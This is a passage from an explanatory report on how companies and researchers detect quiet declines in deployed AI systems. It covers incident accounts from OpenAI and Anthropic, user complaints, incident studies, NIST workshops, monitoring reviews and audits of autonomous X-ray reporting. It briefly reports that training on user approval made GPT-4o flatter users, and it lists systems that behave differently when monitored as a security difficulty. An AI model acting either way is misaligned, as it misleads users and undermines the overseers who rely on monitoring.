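There is also evidence for automated checks. For Codex, OpenAI tested each type of hardware separately and found that some older machines performed slightly worse. It also trained models to predict whether a user would keep using Codex, based on details of a request such as the hardware, time of day and program version. These models gave some support to the same conclusion. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes the finding more credible, although Tibo didn't publish how much worse those machines performed.

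The 3% drop from the limit on words appeared with both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so it is less likely to be due to chance. A drop with only one model would be weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce some drops of that size if Anthropic tried many lines of the instructions on many evaluations. A test that could find this fault therefore existed, or was easy to assemble, but Anthropic hadn't run it before the release. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the standing instructions.

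A language model also found the reasoning-history bug, but too late to help. Human reviewers and an automated review had both passed the faulty code. During the investigation, Anthropic ran its review tool on the code again. With access to all the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This test covered only one bug, which people already knew was there. Anthropic also reported no false-alarm rate, and a reviewer that objected to every change would have found the bug too. A proper trial would mix faulty changes with several hundred sound ones and count how often the tool flagged each kind, as validation studies of LLM judges do with good and bad answers.

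All three findings came after users had complained. The tests could detect a fault once people had a reason to look for it, which is easier than noticing one amid ordinary variation.

### User complaints as a detector

Complaints are the closest thing many chat services have to labels. They don't require anyone to design a test, and they cover uses that no developer thought of. But they are noisy. According to both of Anthropic's accounts, early reports were hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. In 2025 the first reports came in early August, but the company didn't open its investigation until late that month.

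Suppose users complain after 2% of normal sessions and 6% of bad ones. If an update makes every session bad, as with GPT-4o, the complaint rate triples overnight. If only 0.8% of sessions are bad, the rate rises from 2% to about 2.03%. A service with millions of users has enough sessions to measure such a small difference, but that doesn't help if the rate normally moves between 1.8% and 2.2% from day to day.

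Recording which server each complaint comes from makes faults much easier to detect. One would expect 30 complaints from 500 sessions on faulty servers, compared with 10 from 500 sessions elsewhere. For this reason, OpenAI rebuilt the feedback command in Codex to let engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that processed it. The team was soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. Through such reports it found the switching between languages, which hadn't shown up in the product statistics.

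Users are better at noticing a fault than at explaining it. People who wrote that Codex had got worse couldn't know whether the cause was the model, the hardware or their own more complicated setups. Users can also report a decline that hasn't happened. Some people who found a tool brilliant in its first week will be disappointed by the fourth, even if the tool hasn't changed, and a few prominent posts can prompt others to look for faults.

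For some kinds of fault, user approval is a misleading monitor. Many people like flattery, and thumbs-up ratings helped to make GPT-4o flatter users and made the update look good in its trial. Yet OpenAI also relied on user feedback to recognise the problem a few days later. The useful feedback was probably what people wrote about the model, which a count of thumbs leaves out.

### Single cases and incident series

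Four public cases can't show which causes are typical. To learn that, researchers need to study every recorded incident, public or not. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examines such incidents at Microsoft. It identifies infrastructure as the main cause of incidents in services based on large language models, and finds that the time needed to control incidents differs significantly between these and other cloud services.

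An older Google study, *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020), supports the same conclusion. It covered a decade of outages in one large machine-learning system. McGlohon (2021) cites it to support the view that failures are usually not specific to machine learning. The typical causes McGlohon lists are poorly validated releases, overload or load-balancing problems, and unexpected interactions between systems. The outages predate commercial chatbots, but almost the same list would describe Anthropic's 2025 bugs.

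Most of the faults in the table, which OpenAI and Anthropic reported, also lay outside the model, in routing, hardware, settings or the program around the model. The GPT-4o update was an exception. More robust training would not have prevented a routing error or restored a deleted record of reasoning. A drift detector that compares users' requests with last month's would also have missed most of these faults, because the requests hadn't changed.

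The series include only incidents that set off an automatic alarm or that a person reported. They will always include a server that stops responding, but may miss an assistant that gives slightly worse answers for a month. Infrastructure problems could therefore predominate partly because companies notice them more easily. In *ML Outage Fable*, Underwood (2021) argued that model quality in Google's field at the time was so hard to monitor that many incidents were "detected first in public".

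Public reports are a much more selective sample. A company that stops a faulty release before anyone sees it has little reason to write about it, and Anthropic said it doesn't usually share so much detail about its infrastructure. If one company makes 200 faulty changes in a year and catches 190, and another makes 20 and catches 10, then 10 faults reach users at each company. If each publishes its worst four, the public sees the same number of reports from both, although the first caught 95% of its faults and the second caught half. The published cases show that company monitoring can miss faults for weeks, and they give the reasons in unusual detail, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

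Faults that neither staff nor users noticed also go unreported, which biases the reports in the other direction. Faults that customers can't easily see, such as a small rise in wrong answers to difficult questions, are probably the most under-represented. A company could answer part of the question by publishing how many releases it stopped or reversed each quarter and which check prompted each decision. None of the four accounts includes such a count.

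## Surveys and reviews of how organisations monitor their systems

Incident reports cover only a handful of companies. For a wider view, researchers have asked practitioners about monitoring and reviewed what academics, companies and tool makers write about it. This work shows fairly clearly what people find difficult, but it provides much less information about how many organisations monitor their systems, or how well they do it.

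### Workshops at a US standards agency

In April and May 2025, Rao and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three online workshops on monitoring AI systems after release. One had 33 experts from federal agencies, another had 26 invited experts from universities, companies and civil society, and the third had 157 attendees from NIST's AI Consortium. (These add up to 216, although the report also gives a total of over 250.) Staff took notes, and two reviewers sorted the attendees' statements by theme. The team did the same with excerpts from 87 papers, and arrived at six categories of monitoring.

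| Category | What it covers | Some of the difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | No established baselines or alarm thresholds, too few correct answers to test against, drift that is hard to detect |
| Operations | Whether the infrastructure provides a consistent service | Logs scattered over many machines, hidden labour costs |
| Human factors | How people use the system, and the quality and clarity of its output | Little knowledge of who the users are and what they want, underused telemetry |
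| Security | Attacks and misuse | Systems that behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and guidelines | Complex and changing rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | No settled measures of benefit, harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

Declines in ordinary performance belong mainly to the first three categories. Attendees were more concerned with how to monitor functionality than with what to monitor.

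Other difficulties applied to every category. Attendees knew of no trusted standards for monitoring, and one asked whether anybody had assessed the commercial tools. Basic terms were also unsettled, and one attendee asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" A model's developer and the company that builds a product on it each have only part of the information. Some employees use AI services through private accounts, so their employer doesn't know which systems to monitor. User feedback is a poor substitute for labels, because people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

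The answer matters in practice for US federal agencies because a memorandum from the government's budget office, M-25-21, refers to continuous-monitoring requirements for them. Standards may be of limited help to organisations that must comply with European law because, according to one paper that Rao and colleagues cite, "AI system" has a different meaning in the international standards it assessed than in the EU's AI Act.

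The attendees were not a representative sample of organisations that run AI systems. In the largest workshop, about 84 people described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as working for organisations that deploy or distribute AI, and some chose both. The organisers asked attendees to name gaps and barriers, so a long list was to be expected. In the smaller workshops they asked what is monitored today, but the report doesn't give the number of attendees whose organisations monitored anything.

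### Two reviews with different subjects

The two literature reviews from 2025 and 2026 share most of their authors and have almost the same title, but they cover different material. For the 2025 review, Naveed and colleagues collected 100 academic sources and 36 from the *grey literature*, which includes preprints, company websites and tool documentation. They left out large language models and similar systems, and included monitoring methods even if nobody had used them in practice. For the 2026 review, they required evidence of real-world use or development by practitioners, and included generative AI. They don't discuss the 2025 review among the earlier work. The 2025 review is still the better guide to research on conventional models, and the 2026 review to what organisations and tool makers do now.

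Both reviews found that academics and practitioners write about different problems. In the 2025 review, 42% of the 36 grey sources aimed to detect falls in model performance, compared with 30% of the 100 academic ones. Safe and reliable operation was a goal in 22% of academic sources and 14% of grey ones, partly because many academics study machines that could injure someone. A shortage of labels was a more common motivation in grey sources. Naveed and colleagues suggest that academics often assume labels are available. Only two of the 136 sources, both academic, aimed to evaluate monitoring methods.

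The division is sharper for generative AI. Of the 50 sources in the 2026 review that cover it, 46 are grey literature and 33 are the websites of monitoring tools. Many of these websites offer customer numbers as evidence. Coralogix claims that over 4,000 teams use its product, and Superwise claims to have monitored more than 10 billion predictions. Neither figure measures how many faults the product found or missed. Sentry claims that its customers resolve incidents 20–30% faster, which is a more useful outcome to report, but it provides no formal evaluation.

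### What the tools monitor and what people do by hand

The 2026 review divides an AI system into five layers: data preparation, the model, the multi-step work of AI agents, the servers, and the business that uses the output. Most monitoring concentrates on the model. None of the 94 sources covers all five layers, and only eight cover four. A team that monitors only the model can notice that its answers have got worse, but may not be able to tell whether the cause is a missing data column, a server problem or an app update.

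Changes in inputs are among the most frequently monitored properties, but concept drift is monitored in only two sources, probably because detecting it usually requires labels.

Software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people choose what to measure, set up the monitors and investigate alarms. The main automatic responses are blocking unacceptable output and retraining the model, neither of which would repair a broken data supply.

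The most frequently reported difficulty, in 31 sources, is finding which part of a system caused a problem. Unclear responsibilities and missing skills are next, reported in 30 sources, but only ten sources offer monitoring approaches that address any aspect of them. By contrast, 18 sources offer ways to detect and measure drift, although only nine report it as a difficulty. Tool makers may find it easier to sell a drift detector than to settle who has to respond to alarms.

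These counts are only a rough guide to what troubles practitioners, because about two-thirds of the 260 mentions of difficulties come from sources that present a method or tool, whose authors have a reason to emphasise the problem it solves.

### What practitioners report in interviews and surveys

The other third of the mentions come from 16 studies of practitioners, which Naveed and colleagues group by method.

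| Method | Studies | Participants | Mentions of difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 8 | 126 | 44 |
| Surveys | 7 | 720 | 22 |
| Focus groups | 2 | 67 | 11 |
| Workshop | 1 | 30 | 9 |

Two studies used both interviews and a survey and are counted under each, so the numbers of studies add up to 18 and some people may be counted twice. The interview studies found about five or six difficulties each, compared with three for the surveys, although the surveys had nearly six times as many participants. In an interview, an engineer can bring up a problem the researcher hadn't thought of, such as two teams each believing the other handles the alarms.

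Participants worked in finance, healthcare, retail, telecommunications and other fields. The studies can't be combined to estimate how common monitoring is, because they asked different questions of different groups and the review doesn't give their response rates. The review also selected studies because they dealt with monitoring, so organisations that have never considered it are probably under-represented.

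There is also little empirical evidence or practical guidance on monitoring the performance of AI in healthcare, according to a 2024 review by Andersen and colleagues that Naveed and colleagues cite.

### A percentage without a method

TechTarget's *How leaders can spot AI drift before it hurts the business* reports that only 48% of organisations monitor their AI systems in production for accuracy, drift and misuse, citing a 2025 survey by the company Pacific AI. The article doesn't give the survey's sample, response rate or question wording, and the figure isn't usable evidence without them.

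A low response rate alone could make a survey's estimate very inaccurate. Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 organisations, 100 reply, and 48 of those say that they monitor their systems. The true share is 4.8% if none of the others do, and 94.8% if all of them do. Neither extreme is likely, but organisations that are proud of their monitoring may be more willing to reply, so the 48% among respondents may be too high.

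The question's wording also affects the figure, which combines three activities. A company that measures accuracy every day but doesn't look for misuse might answer no if the question required all three, and yes if one was enough. A bank with 50 models might also answer yes even if it monitors only the most important one. The share of organisations that monitor something can therefore be much higher than the share of systems that are monitored.

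### What a "yes" leaves out

Even a perfect survey of this kind would show only how many organisations monitor their models, not whether the monitoring works. Suppose 100 organisations each monitor one model, 20 of the models suffer a harmful fall in performance within a year, and the monitors detect ten of these. The survey would correctly record that all 100 organisations monitor their models, but it would not show that the monitors missed half of the harmful falls.

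A better question would be whether the monitor has ever caught a real problem. In this example, ten organisations would say yes and 90 would say no. Of those 90, 80 had models that stayed healthy and ten had monitors that failed. A year without alarms would look the same to both groups until labels or complaints revealed the difference.

In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues recommend testing monitors on past incidents or deliberately introduced faults before using them, and checking a sample of cases that the monitor did not flag. For example, an organisation could blank out a column in a copy of last month's data and see whether the monitor raises an alarm.

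A survey could then ask for records in place of opinions:

- When did the organisation last test the monitor with a known fault, and did it raise an alarm?
- How many alarms did it raise in the past year, and how many of those did labels confirm?
- Who first noticed the last confirmed fall in performance: the monitor, the staff or a customer?

The answers would still come from the organisation itself. At one of the NIST workshops, an attendee asked why anyone should trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures are so common. An outside auditor could check a test record or an alarm log, but not a general assurance that monitoring takes place.

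### When automation removes the labels

Some organisations can check their AI systems with little extra effort because people still do the same work as the AI. When a radiologist reads every chest X-ray, the hospital can compare those readings with the AI system's results in a *discrepancy audit*. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) examines what would happen if the AI system reported X-rays it considers normal without a human reading them.

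Letting AI report chest X-rays with no abnormality on its own is attractive because chest X-rays make up about 40% of diagnostic imaging and Britain is short of radiologists. One product, made by Oxipit, already has a European CE mark for this use, which certifies that it meets the requirements for sale. When Nash and colleagues wrote in April 2026, UK rules on medical radiation still prohibited this use by requiring a human operator to sign off every report. The UK regulator of medical devices had announced plans for clearer standards on monitoring AI products once they are in use.

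With autonomous reporting, the hospital would have no radiologists' labels for the X-rays that the system reports as normal. Radiologists would still read the X-rays that the system considers abnormal, so the hospital would learn about false alarms but not about missed abnormalities, which are the dangerous mistakes.

Nash and colleagues cite studies in which systems set up for this purpose detected over 99% of abnormal X-rays but recognised only 28% to 67% of normal ones. If 3,000 of a hospital's next 10,000 X-rays were abnormal, a system that detected 99% of those and recognised half of the normal ones would report 3,530 X-rays as normal, 30 of them wrongly. If its detection rate fell to 95%, it would report 3,650 as normal, 150 of them wrongly.

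Five times as many patients now get a false all-clear, but the radiologists would hardly notice. The number of X-rays they read falls from 6,470 to 6,350, and the share that are abnormal falls from 46% to 45%. An ordinary change in the mix of patients could shift those figures just as much.

Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the system reported as normal. If they re-read one in ten, they would expect to find about three missed abnormalities among 353 X-rays before the decline and about 15 among 365 after it, assuming they spot every one. Radiologists would then still do a tenth of the readings that automation had saved. If they re-read fewer, the hospital would take longer to notice a decline of the same size.

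The selection has to be random. In the workflow that Nash and colleagues suggest, doctors could ask a radiologist to look at an X-ray again, and under UK data protection law patients would need a way to opt out of autonomous reporting. Both would produce extra human readings, but from unusual groups of patients. Doctors would mostly ask about patients whose symptoms don't fit a normal result, so the system would look worse than it is. Reports of patient harm are even less suitable as the main check, because hospitals report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

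The hospital also has to decide beforehand what "normal" means, since there is no agreed definition. Some researchers have used a separate class, "unremarkable", for X-rays with minor findings that don't matter. If the system counts a harmless old scar as normal and the radiologist doesn't, the audit will record a mistake even though the patient wasn't harmed.

Human readers' performance can drift too. Nash and colleagues warn that radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays may become less confident about calling one normal, and that trainees would get too little practice with normal ones. They suggest remedies such as giving radiologists a random share of normal X-rays and having trainees re-read some of the system's normal reports. The audit sample could also provide some of this practice if the hospital mixed it unmarked into the ordinary worklist, so that radiologists judged each X-ray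 without knowing whether the system had passed it.
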